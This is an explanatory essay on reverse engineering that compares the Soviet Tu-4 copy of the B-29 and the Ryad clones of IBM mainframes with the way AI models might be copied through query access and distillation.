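# Reverse engineering of deployed technology, from the Tu-4 bomber to AI model distillation

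## What a rival can learn from a product

Reverse engineering means studying a finished product to work out how it was designed or made. Carmakers do it to each other's cars, armed forces do it to captured weapons, and AI developers now do something close to it with each other's models. For ordinary goods it is mostly legal. *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) explains that under American law the buyer of a product may generally take it apart, measure it and test it. The law protects a trade secret only against improper methods such as trespass, deceit or breach of an agreement.

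*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979), which traces how the Soviet Union built up its computer industry, distinguishes a product from the technology behind it. Technology, in this sense, is the know-how that people need to define, design, build, maintain and use a product. Handing over the product transfers technology only to the extent that it reveals some of that know-how. Someone who buys a loaf of bread, for example, can find out most of what is in it, but will have a harder time working out the oven temperature and can't learn from the loaf how the baker could feel that the dough was ready.

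Some products reveal much more than others. Samuelson and Scotchmer point out that much of the know-how behind manufactured goods stays in the factory when the goods go to market, while information products carry more of it with them. A film's know-how is all visible on its surface, but recovering a computer program's know-how from the code that machines run takes patient analysis.

Critics of American export controls in the 1970s complained that officials focused too much on products and too little on skills, according to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of technology transfer to the Soviet Union. The rules now cover both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version current in August 2026, defines technology as the information necessary for an item's development, production, use or repair, including whatever a person can learn just by looking at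 the item.

### Four things a rival may want

Goodman's definition covers several abilities, and a rival can have one without the others. The rival may want the product's design, the know-how to make the product, or the ability to use it or build its successor.

A product's design is what it consists of and how its parts work together. A teardown, or taking a product apart to identify and measure its components, recovers the design better than it recovers anything else. For some makers, the design is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the term "build-to-print" technology for drawings from which an "inherently capable" maker can produce an item without the supplier's help and without learning the supplier's design methods or detailed manufacturing know-how. The drawings are enough mainly because such a maker already knows how to produce items of that kind.

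Know-how is the skills, tools and procedures of production. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written for the Pentagon by a Defense Science Board task force of officials and industry executives, called "the detail of how to do things" the essence of the four industries it examined: airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. The critical know-how was in design and development for jet engines and in manufacturing for semiconductors. The panels on airframes and instruments wrote instead about the experience of whole organisations, or "corporate memory". A country could therefore be close to copying one advanced product and far from copying another, even if it had equally good specimens of both.

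Using complex equipment is easier than making it, but it still requires trained operators, spare parts and people who can do repairs. Sellers often supply this help and pass on some know-how with it. The Defense Science Board wanted tight controls on products that came with extensive operating or maintenance instructions, because the instructions contain elements of design and manufacturing practice. It added that this practice is usually dated, since it goes back to the years when the maker developed the product.

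Building the successor is the most demanding of the four because it requires knowing the reasons behind the design as well as the design itself. The Board contrasted two kinds of export. One is a full package of design and manufacturing information with teaching, which gives the receiver a base for further advances of its own. The other is manufacturing equipment with only "point design" information, meaning one worked-out solution without its background, its rationale or the alternatives. A rival with a point design can repeat the product but has little information to guide changes to it.

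A rival may also care only about what a product does. Goodman distinguishes an exact copy, whose parts would fit the original, from a functional duplicate, which does the same work and runs the same programs but is built differently inside. A functional duplicate is enough for most military and commercial purposes, and it can be much easier to make.

### Ways of getting hold of a product

A rival can capture a product, as the Soviet Union did with the American B-29 bombers it copied as the Tu-4. It can buy one, openly or through an intermediary. It can build the product under licence, often with drawings and help from the owner. If the owner keeps the machine and sells only a service, the rival can pay for query access, which lets it choose inputs and see outputs but not how the machine gets from one to the other.

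The Defense Science Board ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how much know-how they convey. Turnkey factories (complete plants that the supplier sets up for the buyer) ranked highest, followed closely by licences that include extensive teaching and joint ventures. Plain product sales ranked near the bottom, just above sales literature and trade exhibits. A licence could rank almost anywhere, since some licences involve years of instruction and others give only permission to use a patent. The effective arrangements all involved a long exchange, typically lasting several years, in which the receiver asks for specific information, applies it, runs into something new and asks again. The Board considered reverse engineering "rarely an effective technique" for discovering *current* design and manufacturing technology.

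That verdict deserves some caution, because the Board itself called the ranking arbitrary and it rests on the panels' judgement, not a count of cases. The task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, was also an executive at Texas Instruments, and the report includes complaints about how slowly the government licensed high-technology sales to communist countries. A finding that product sales reveal little suited companies that wanted to make such sales. Still, Goodman, an academic writing three years later, gave a similar account of the early Soviet computer industry. The industry learned about Western work mostly from technical literature, made hardly any use of joint ventures and other arrangements that rely on personal contact, and acquired little Western technology.

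A rival can also learn through theft or hiring, neither of which is reverse engineering. A thief can take what the owner never meant to release, such as process records, source code or unreleased drawings. But much of the know-how behind advanced weapons is tacit, meaning that people have it through practice and nobody has written it down. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A rival can, however, hire the people who have this know-how. Because a rival that caught up may have had documents or former employees as well as the product, it is easy to overstate how much it learned from the product.

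### What an AI company sells

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that takes in a user's text and produces an answer. *Background*, by the American telecommunications agency NTIA, describes a model's weights as the numerical parameters that determine its output for a given input. Each weight is a number attached to a connection in a network of simple calculating units. The weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, fill a file on the order of a terabyte, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

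A model's weights are numbers that a computer sets through training. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. If *x* is the input and *w* the full set of weights, the model computes *f*(*x*, *w*), and training is a search for a *w* that gives good outputs across a vast range of *x*. The search is expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warns that an attacker who obtained them would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model.

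A thief with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model at once and train it further, but does not learn how to produce such a model from scratch, because the weights do not include a list of the training data or a record of the experiments that failed. In the Defense Science Board's terms, the weights are something like a point design, although an unusually complete one, because copying the file reproduces the product perfectly and at almost no cost, which was not true of any captured bomber.

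Most customers of commercial AI models have only query access. Their software sends questions to the model through an API (application programming interface) and receives the answers. The model runs on computers its owner controls, so these customers never get the weights.

Selling answers this way gives up much less than selling a machine. The buyer of a machine can dismantle it in private, and the seller cannot take it back. The owner of a model can log every question, limit how many a customer asks, hide part of the output, close an account or replace the model overnight. The API fully supplies only one of the four things a rival may want, the ability to use the product. The owner can withdraw that access, and keeps the design and the know-how.

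A language model's answers may give away more than a bomber's flight does, because they can also serve as material for building a copy. The answers are text, and developers train language models on text. A rival can collect a large set of questions and answers, pairs of *x* and *f*(*x*, *w*), and train its own model to respond in the same way, a method known as distillation. The rival can do this without ever seeing *w*. If the method works, it gets a functional duplicate with different weights and possibly a different design.

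Query access is therefore hard to place on the 1976 ranking. It is formally a guarded product sale, which would put it near the bottom. But the customer can ask a question, apply the answer, find a gap and ask again, much like the engineers in the arrangements at the top. The questions go to the product, however, and not to the people who made it, so the answers are mostly about the customer's tasks and seldom about how to train a model. Whether this protects the owner is an empirical question.

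### Some leakage and enough leakage

Leakage here means any gain in a rival's capability that comes from the leader's use or sale of its technology. A monopolist, meaning a firm or state that alone holds a technology and wants to keep it that way, almost always leaks something by selling or using its AI. The Defense Science Board, which thought little of product sales as a channel, granted that even passive contact shows a rival which approaches succeed, so that it can concentrate its effort on them. Samuelson and Scotchmer expect a reverse engineer to spend less than the original inventor, partly because it can skip the approaches that do not work.

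The harder question is whether a product reveals enough to end its maker's monopoly. It does if what the monopolist sold or showed lets a rival obtain something that does the same job well enough to replace the original, while that job still matters. For AI, another question is whether the monopolist could prevent this by running the model only inside its own organisation.

A rival can learn a lot from a product without wiping out the first maker's advantage. Samuelson and Scotchmer break a follower's work into four stages. It has to notice that the product is worth copying, extract the know-how, apply it in prototypes and retooled factories, and bring its own version to market. Each stage can take time and money, and either the delay or the expense may protect the first maker for long enough to earn back its investment. They make an exception for copying that becomes very cheap and quick.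 One example is plug-moulding, in which a boatbuilder forms a mould directly from a competitor's finished hull. Some American states banned the practice in the 1970s and 1980s. The copier can skip much of the know-how by using the product itself as a production tool. Distillation looks similar, which is one reason to take it more seriously than an ordinary teardown.

A larger leak does not always mean a shorter monopoly. Suppose a leader gains a capability in year 0, and a rival working alone would gain it in year 10. If studying the leader's product gets the rival there in year 6, leakage has saved it four years, but the leader has still had a six-year monopoly. If another rival would have needed only two years alone and leakage saved it one, the monopoly would last only one year, even though less leaked. The Defense Science Board called lead time extremely perishable because a lagging country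 advances through its own efforts and the general spread of knowledge, whatever the leader allows it to buy. The Board thought a conceptual breakthrough was easier to protect than a run of small improvements, because few people can practise it at first and they know that it is valuable.

Scholars disagree about how much latecomers gain from a leader's work. International relations theory has tended to assume an "advantage of backwardness", by which latecomers close the gap fairly easily by drawing on the leader's research. Gilli and Gilli (2018) dispute this for modern weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They note that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, while China has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. They attribute the change to the growing complexity of technology, which has made imitation so demanding that it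 no longer saves time or money. If they are right, a rival's success now depends less on the product it copies and more on its own capabilities.

Five facts about each case make it possible to compare a bomber with a chatbot:

- **What the rival held.** One damaged specimen, a working fleet, a set of drawings with visiting engineers and a few million answers are very different starting points.
- **What it learned from that.** This means the design, the know-how, the ability to use the product or the ability to build its successor, leaving out whatever came from theft, hired staff or published research.
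- **What else it needed.** The Defense Science Board listed a well-defined goal with resources behind it, key people already competent in the field, and an industry able to supply parts, instruments and manufacturing equipment. For AI the list would include chips and electricity.
- **How long the work took,** from getting hold of the product to having a version that people could use in earnest.
- **The lag that remained,** counted from the date when the leader first had the capability to the date when the rival had it. A perfect copy can still leave its maker a generation behind, if the leader has moved on to the next model in the meantime.

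## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The Tu-4 was a Soviet four-engined bomber of the late 1940s and a near copy of the B-29 Superfortress, the American bomber that dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. The Soviet Union built it in about two years with three flyable B-29s, the wreck of a fourth and some manuals, but without a licence from Boeing, production drawings or visiting engineers. The case is probably the best evidence that having a specimen can be enough to copy a technology, although much of what went into the Tu-4 did not come from the specimens.

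### How the Soviet Union got its B-29s

Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* reports that by the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft but, by one estimate, only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type. Soviet officials had been asking the United States for heavy bombers since 1941, mostly through Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied arms to allies. Geust's *Aircraft Deliveries to the Soviet Union* describes a delegation that arrived in 1941 prepared to fly home some B-17s, an earlier heavy bomber. The Americans refused, even after the delegation's leader tried to appeal to President Roosevelt, and the delegation settled for five medium bombers. In 1943 Soviet officials slipped the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft they wanted, but they did not get it.

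The American position may have been softening by 1944. On 10 June Harriman, the ambassador in Moscow, told Stalin that deliveries of heavy bombers and training for their crews could begin that autumn, once the two countries had agreed on American use of bases in the Soviet Far East. Harriman reported this in the telegram *Stalin and Harriman discuss Far East Air Power* (1944), but did not name a type of bomber. The deliveries never came, but the Soviet Union obtained a B-29 seven weeks after the conversation.

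On 29 July 1944 an American crew returning from a raid on a steelworks in Manchuria landed a B-29 named *Ramp Tramp* near Vladivostok. Three more B-29s came down in the Soviet Union that year, according to VVS Air War's *The Soviet Union's B-29 Superfortresses*. On 20 August a crew bailed out of a damaged B-29, which crashed near Khabarovsk. The *General H. H. Arnold Special* and *Ding Hao!* landed near Vladivostok on 11 and 21 November. Because the Soviet Union had a neutrality pact with Japan, it interned the aircraft and their crews. In January 1945 it let the crews "escape" through Iran but kept the bombers.

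The United States had withheld the B-29 from sale, but the Soviet Union obtained it because American crews flew it against Japan. Pilots had orders to head for Soviet territory if they couldn't get back to base, so the loss was foreseeable.

Soviet engineers had documents to work from as well as the aircraft. Smithsonian magazine reports that Soviet intelligence already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29, and the test pilots found more manuals on board. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site and a weak source, these went to the design bureau, whose engineers worked from them. A flight or maintenance manual cannot replace a production drawing, but it can explain what a system is supposed to do, which is hard to work out from unlabelled switches.

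Semyon Reidel, a naval test pilot who read English, relabelled the controls of *Ramp Tramp* with the help of a dictionary and first flew it in January 1945. The head of the Soviet navy then sent Moscow an enthusiastic report on the bomber's light alloys, pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns and radar. Soviet industry could not make any of these at the time.

### Stalin's order

On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29, to be ready within two years. The job went to Andrei Tupolev, a leading aircraft designer whom Stalin had jailed in the late 1930s. Tupolev was already working on his own long-range bomber, the Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), which he believed could beat the B-29 in range and payload, but Stalin cancelled it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) reports that the Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation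 equipment. Both accounts can be true, because Soviet designers had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s and could design another, but the country was short of factories that could make the equipment inside it.

Stalin had a practical reason to forbid improvements. The parts of an aircraft have to fit together, so changing one means changing those around it, and every change needs new design work and approval. Tupolev held suppliers to the Boeing sample even when they lobbied for their own products. He did this partly to protect himself, because Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, supervised the project and might have taken a harmless change for treason.

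This fear explains some of the odder stories about the Tu-4. The team reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and matched the interior paint exactly. Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project, said in a 1991 interview that such details kept the police from accusing the team of ignoring Stalin's instructions. Much of what historians know about the project comes from Kerber, who was writing about his own boss, so the stories of Tupolev's cunning may be slightly exaggerated.

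### How the team copied a part

Tupolev's team dismantled one of the three intact aircraft, the *Arnold Special*, kept *Ding Hao!* on the ground as a reference, and kept *Ramp Tramp* flying to gather data and train crews. The engineers began taking the *Arnold Special* apart in July 1945, reversing the order in which Boeing had assembled it.

An altimeter, for example, went through roughly these steps. Technicians recorded its position and connections, removed it, then numbered, measured, weighed, photographed and described it. Specialists identified its materials, and draftsmen drew it. A government ministry ordered the part from a particular factory, which had to set up production and satisfy Tupolev's bureau that its copy matched the original.

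The third step, finding out what a part was made of, was sometimes the hardest. Measuring a seal or a hose did not show how to make its material. The team had particular trouble with American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. Some alloys were also new to Soviet industry, so factories had to learn to produce the material before they could produce the part.

Smithsonian magazine puts the work at some 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings, which took a thousand draftsmen. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives the same figures for parts and drawings, but it was reporting the same research, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Other accounts give 105,000 as the number of *drawings*. Smithsonian's version seems likelier because it has a separate figure for the drawings, but the 105,000 figure is too uncertain to rely on.

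More than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations worked on the copy. For each part on order, a dispatcher in Tupolev's bureau filled out four cards, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the factory and the supplier's ministry. Every ministry involved named a senior official, often a deputy minister, who had to explain late or shoddy parts to Beria. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day. Few governments could run a project this way, and no private company could.

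### Inches and millimetres

Boeing designed the B-29 in inches, and Soviet industry worked in millimetres. Redrawing a part in metric is tedious but simple. (Smithsonian magazine contradicts itself on whether Tupolev converted the units. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the draftsmen did.) Matching the metal was harder, because the standard skin of the B-29 was aluminium sheet 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and Soviet mills could not roll that thickness.

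Replacing each sheet with the nearest metric size would introduce errors that add up over a whole bomber, because a panel's weight is proportional to its thickness. If the choice were between 1.5 mm and 1.8 mm, always using the thicker sheet would make the skin 13 percent heavier, reducing the bomber's range or bomb load. Always using the thinner sheet would make the skin about 5 percent lighter but might leave some panels too weak.

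The engineers therefore had to work out how strong each aluminium part needed to be. They could use thinner sheet for parts with strength to spare, and chose thicker sheet for those that carried heavy loads. The Tu-4's skin was between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, and in places it was stronger than Boeing's. The authorities also relaxed the official Soviet strength margins to avoid further redesign. The first Tu-4 weighed about 340 kg more than a B-29, an increase of less than one percent.

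This part of the work was closer to design than to copying. Engineers can measure a panel's thickness without learning why it was chosen, and they don't need to know the reason if they can match the thickness. Tupolev's engineers couldn't match it, so they had to work out some of Boeing's reasoning about loads. They probably learned more from the sheet metal than from the parts they could duplicate exactly.

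### What the team did not copy

The most important exception was the engine, which was not copied from the B-29's. The B-29 used the Wright R-3350, which produced 2,200 horsepower and was prone to catching fire. The Tu-4 used the 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, designed by the Soviet engine designer Arkadiy Shvetsov. Soviet factories had built a nine-cylinder Wright engine under licence in the 1930s, and Shvetsov's bureau began developing an 18-cylinder engine from it in 1938. After several rather unsuccessful versions, this work led to the ASh-73, so the Soviet and American engines were related.

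The project might have gone very differently without this engine. An aircraft engine has to survive high temperatures and stresses for many hours. The Soviet Union had learned to make one from an earlier American licence and years of its own development, not from the captured bombers.

Early ASh-73TK replacement engines overheated, and propellers failed frequently. "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," the director of the Tupolev Museum told an audience in 2001, according to CBS News. Soviet engineers eventually fixed the overheating.

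Tupolev's team also replaced the American machine guns with 23 mm Soviet cannon, which hit harder and had a longer range. Instead of the interned bombers' radio, it copied a later American model that the Soviet Union had received in Lend-Lease medium bombers. The team did not copy the device that identified an aircraft as friendly, because a Soviet bomber had no use for American recognition signals.

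Soviet industry could not make tyres large enough for the bomber, and Smithsonian magazine reports that agents went to buy them on the war surplus market in the West. Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums, says in *An American in Moscow* that the Soviet government also tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes in 1946. It adds that this left many Western experts speechless. They had dismissed a German newspaper's report of a Soviet copy because they thought Soviet industry could not produce one.

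### The fire-control computers

The system that aimed the guns was the hardest part to copy. The B-29's crew sat in pressurised compartments, so its designers could not cut large openings for gunners to fire through. The gunners aimed through sights in transparent blisters, and electrical links transmitted their aim to turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. General Electric's analog computers, which represent quantities by voltages or the positions of moving parts, calculated where the guns should point. Switching circuits also let one gunner take over another's turret.

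A fire-control computer is harder to copy than a wing rib, which is mostly a matter of shape and material. The computer's accuracy depends on how its parts behave together, so it can aim badly even with every part in the right place. It also needed intricate components and switches that no Soviet factory had ever made. According to VVS Air War, the *Arnold Special*, the aircraft the team dismantled, had flown through a typhoon and lost its fire-control system and radar before it landed, though the team could also examine *Ding Hao!* and *Ramp Tramp*.

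The engineer in charge, I. I. Toropov, got the system working, which amazed Tupolev. The change of guns makes this more impressive, because a 23 mm shell follows a different path from a machine-gun bullet, and an exact copy of the American computer would presumably have aimed the new cannon wrongly. If so, Toropov's team must have understood the calculation well enough to change it.

### The copy in service

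By late summer 1946 the team had a full-scale mock-up. A passenger version, the Tu-70, flew before the bomber did, on 27 November. It combined a new fuselage with major parts of a real B-29. Ingenium says these were the wings and tail of the dismantled aircraft, while VVS Air War traces the wing to the B-29 that crashed. The first Tu-4 rolled out of the factory at Kazan, east of Moscow, on 28 February 1947 and first flew on 19 May.

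Western observers saw the Tu-4 on 3 August 1947 at the air show at Tushino, near Moscow. Three of the bombers flew over, and the observers took them for the three B-29s that the Soviet Union had kept after they landed there during the war. A fourth aircraft, the Tu-70 transport, followed, and it must have been newly built.

The Tu-4 suffered from runaway propellers, failing de-icing systems and landing gear that would not extend. It became fully operational only in 1948 and 1949. On 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. Production ended in 1952 after about 847 aircraft.

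The Soviet copy first flew 23 months after Stalin's order and entered large-scale service about four years after it. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942 and entered combat in June 1944, so the Soviet Union was nearly five years behind the United States on both counts. Copying was not obviously cheap, either. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the American B-29 programme at around $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project, and says the Soviet Union also spent more on its bomber than on any earlier aviation project.

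Ingenium reports that the Soviet bomber command expected a home-grown design to enter service only in the early 1950s. Copying the B-29 may therefore have saved two or three years, though nobody can know how the Samolet 64 would have turned out. Those years mattered because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and needed an aircraft to carry the weapon.

The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York, but only on a one-way mission. The Americans had flown their B-29s against Japan from bases in China and the Pacific, but the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States, so the same design was much less useful to it. The threat was still serious enough for the United States to build new air defences, including the Nike anti-aircraft missile.

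The United States, meanwhile, was moving to jet bombers. Its B-47 first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4, and entered service in 1951. B-29 losses in the Korean War confirmed that the propeller-driven design was out of date. Tupolev's own jet bomber, the Tu-16, began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

Smithsonian magazine and Air & Space Forces Magazine both argue that the Tu-4 project mattered most for how it trained Soviet industry. Hundreds of suppliers had to meet a foreign standard in materials, electronics and precision, thousands of workers learned new skills, and the Soviet space programme later borrowed Tupolev's management methods. The Tu-16 is also some evidence for this view, since the Soviet lag in bombers, measured by entry into service, fell from about five years with the Tu-4 to about three with the Tu-16.

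That comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the B-29. Geust regards the Tu-4 as the peak of a longer process in which Soviet institutes systematically studied Lend-Lease aircraft. The industry had also built enormous numbers of aircraft during the war, though most were simple. Still, the argument is plausible because the order to copy a finished aircraft gave every supplier exact targets, and the suppliers had to work out for themselves how to meet them. What they learned remained useful after the bomber was obsolete, although weapons have since become far more complex.

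## The Soviet clones of IBM mainframes

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union set out to copy the IBM System/360, a family of mainframes, large computers that organisations used for payrolls, stock records and engineering calculations. Together with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland, it developed a version called the Unified System (ES EVM in its Russian abbreviation), also known as Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". Tupolev had been ordered to reproduce a whole bomber, but the Ryad engineers only had to build a computer that would run IBM's programs, and they were mostly free to decide what went inside it.

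### Why the Soviet Union followed IBM

In the early 1960s, Soviet institutes built many kinds of computers that could not run each other's programs. Goodman explains that users had to write most of their own software and do their own repairs. They also altered their machines so much that a program might not run even on another computer of the same model. An enterprise that outgrew its computer had to rewrite all its programs for the next one.

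IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, solved this problem with a family of compatible computers, so a program written for a small model would also run on the larger ones. IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers by 1970. The Soviet Ural-10 family appeared at about the same time, but it was hard to program and poorly suited to business data. Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of them.

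In January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's design, mainly to get access to IBM's software. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that the country's stock of software was roughly where America's had been in 1960. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who wrote the history, was the Unified System's chief designer from 1977 to 1990 and is hardly neutral, but Goodman gives a similar account. IBM's design also carried less risk because it had already succeeded. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), it also let the Soviet Union fill gaps in its own production with imported IBM equipment.

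Some opponents found copying IBM degrading and, out of national pride, preferred a design from within the Soviet bloc. Sergei Lebedev, whose institute had designed the BESM-6, the most powerful Soviet computer of the time, objected because he doubted that compatibility would be much use. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that Lebedev expected large and small computers to do different kinds of work, so nobody would need to move programs between them.

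Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural computers, and M. K. Sulim, the deputy minister who had started the project, opposed following IBM's design. In 1969 they argued for using similar machines from ICL in Britain or Siemens in West Germany as the model, because those companies were ready to help. Several East European governments were also reluctant to follow IBM, since they already had licences to build other Western designs. Soviet leaders settled on IBM in December 1969, and Rameev and Sulim left the project.

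### What the engineers copied

A computer's instruction set is the list of basic operations it can perform, such as adding two numbers, with a code for each. A program runs as a sequence of these codes. If two computers respond to every code the same way and store their data in the same format, a program should give the same results on both, even if their circuits are different.

The Ryad designers therefore adopted IBM's instruction set and data formats exactly, which meant giving up some Soviet conventions. IBM stored text and numbers in units of eight binary digits, the modern byte, while the BESM-6 used units of six and the Minsk computers used units of seven.

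The designers could not simply copy the layer below the instructions. Most Ryad models, like most of IBM's, carried out each instruction as a series of smaller steps, called a microprogram, stored in a special memory. These steps open and close paths between the machine's circuits in the right order, so they depend on how fast the circuits work. IBM had written its microprograms for an older kind of circuit than the integrated circuits in the Ryads. The CIA's then-secret study *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that the difference in speed made IBM's microprograms practically useless to Soviet engineers. The engineers may have tried them anyway in one of the first models, the ES-1020, which would help to explain its early failures. The first few machines went back to the Minsk factory for redesign within two months.

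The engineers had to write new microprograms and build new circuits. Their machines' addition and multiplication times differed from those of the IBM machines, which suggests that the arithmetic procedures were also new.

The CIA's study describes two tests of how well this worked. An unmodified IBM operating system ran on the East German ES-1040 and handled application programs without problems, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed. Two tests are not much evidence, and the Hungarian failure may not have come from a faulty instruction set. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) attributes similar trouble partly to a lack of memory, since many IBM programs needed more than a Ryad had.

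According to the same 1977 study, the East Germans did so well by secretly acquiring an IBM computer, or major parts of one, and then dismantling, measuring and analysing it. Scientists and engineers then spent at least 7,000 man-years developing production prototypes. This sounds like the work on the Tu-4, and the CIA thought at the time that the East Germans were trying to duplicate IBM's actual parts. Its 1980 study, however, describes an ES-1040 circuit board that did not seem to come from any Western original. The machine also combined features that no single IBM model had, and it was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM counterpart. If the 1977 account is right, the East Germans used the teardown to understand IBM's computer and then designed their own.

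### Why documents helped more than hardware

The main finding of the CIA's 1980 study is that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, helped the Ryad developers more than getting and studying IBM hardware did. The developers wanted to reproduce how the computer responded to programs, which IBM had to describe in detail for programmers. An engineer with only the machine would have had to work out that behavior by experiment and could easily have missed a rare case.

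IBM could not have kept this information to itself without hurting its business. As Levin points out, the company had to write manuals for customers and branches worldwide, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. An American embargo restricted sales of the computers to the Soviet bloc but did little to stop the manuals.

Levin writes that by 1967 everyone understood that the developers could not continue without hands-on experience of an IBM computer. Soviet programmers went to East Germany to use one in 1970, and Levin's institute started up its own second-hand System/360 in 1971. The CIA dates the first secret Soviet acquisitions to the mid-to-late 1960s, so other institutes may have had IBM machines earlier. In 1973 the CIA judged that having the hardware had probably sped up the building of a prototype but had not sped up the move from the laboratory to mass production.

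Documents could also mislead Soviet engineers. The ES-1050, one of the largest early models, used circuit boards with 12 layers of wiring, where American designers would typically have used no more than four. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but had not noticed that American manufacturers were losing interest in them. Each added layer led to more defective boards, a problem manufacturers would discover in production long before journals reported it.

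IBM's software was hard to copy, even with so much documentation. Western experts estimated that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The work was tedious, and young programmers disliked it. The copies kept the commands and system messages in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

The Soviet programmers also made no significant improvements to the software they copied. The CIA attributed this partly to a shortage of good systems programmers and partly to a poor understanding of why IBM had structured its software that way. Because the programmers lacked that understanding, the code they copied was much like the Defense Science Board's "point design".

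### How far behind the copies were, and why

In its 1980 study, the CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. The 1977 study had put the lag at roughly ten years, but seven fits the dates better, because the first System/360s appeared in 1965 and serial production of the Ryads began in late 1972. The CIA expected the lag to grow to some 15 years in the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

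The chips were the biggest problem. In 1974 Polish engineers finished the ES-1032, which used a full range of American-type chips from Texas Instruments' catalogue. Its processor, main memory and data channels fitted into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. Przhijalkovskiy argues that only the components could explain the difference, since all these computers had the same architecture (the instruction set, data formats and general organisation that a programmer sees). The comparison isolates the effect of the chips unusually well, although the Poles also used larger circuit boards and a newer kind of memory. Soviet designers could not do the same because the military forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent.

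Soviet factories made few usable chips in the early 1970s, and the armed forces got them first. Workers often wired the computers by hand, and the disk drives and printers were years out of date. In a 1977 study, the CIA estimated that installed Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, when Western users considered at least 16 to 18 necessary to justify a computer's cost. Soviet factories had production quotas to meet and little reason to provide the repairs, documentation and working software that IBM supplied to its customers.

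Production also fell far short of the plans. A senior planner had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads for the years 1971 to 1975. When six models went on show in Moscow in May 1973, hardly any of the equipment was working, according to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*. The CIA estimated that the bloc built about 1,700 Ryads in those five years, 1,370 of them in the Soviet Union. The true number was probably lower, because Przhijalkovskiy's later table has only 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria combined. Output then rose sharply:

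| Period | Soviet and Bulgarian Ryads built | Most numerous model | Speed of that model (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–75 | 1,025 | ES-1020 | 20,000 |
| 1976–80 | 5,195 | ES-1022 | 80,000 |
| 1981–85 | 5,465 | ES-1045 | 660,000 |
| 1986–90 | 5,231 | ES-1036 | 400,000 |

By 1997, 16,919 of the clones had been built, less than half the number of System/360s that IBM had built by 1970. This was still a big increase for Soviet users. The most common earlier family, the Minsk computers of the 1960s and early 1970s, had numbered 3,906.

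### Did copying condemn Soviet computing to lag?

Many people have blamed the decision to copy IBM for the decline of Soviet computing. A post on the Scanalyst forum, *RYAD*, calls it a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, who had to chase a fast-moving competitor with components that were years behind. A forum post is weak evidence, but the CIA had made part of the same argument in 1980. It said that once factories, programmers and users had invested in IBM's architecture, the Soviet bloc had to keep following IBM or lose compatibility.

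Virtual memory, which lets a program treat disk storage almost as if it were main memory, is a good example. The CIA thought that Soviet or East German engineers could have added it to their early Ryads in their own way, but those machines could not then have run IBM's operating systems. The engineers added it to the next generation instead, the way IBM had. IBM was also making its machines harder to copy by moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms. The CIA expected Soviet intelligence to respond by trying to steal the microprograms.

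Compatibility also limited what Soviet designers could do about their chip problem. By the late 1970s fast mainframes needed hundreds of types of large chips, each with many circuits. The Soviet electronics industry did not want to make so many types in small numbers. It suggested building mainframes from a few standard microprocessors, but such machines would not have been compatible with IBM's computers or even with the existing Ryads. The designers chose to build the next models with older, smaller chips and wait for the large ones. Przhijalkovskiy admits that this choice "programmed" a growing technological inferiority, though he says nobody could see another realistic solution.

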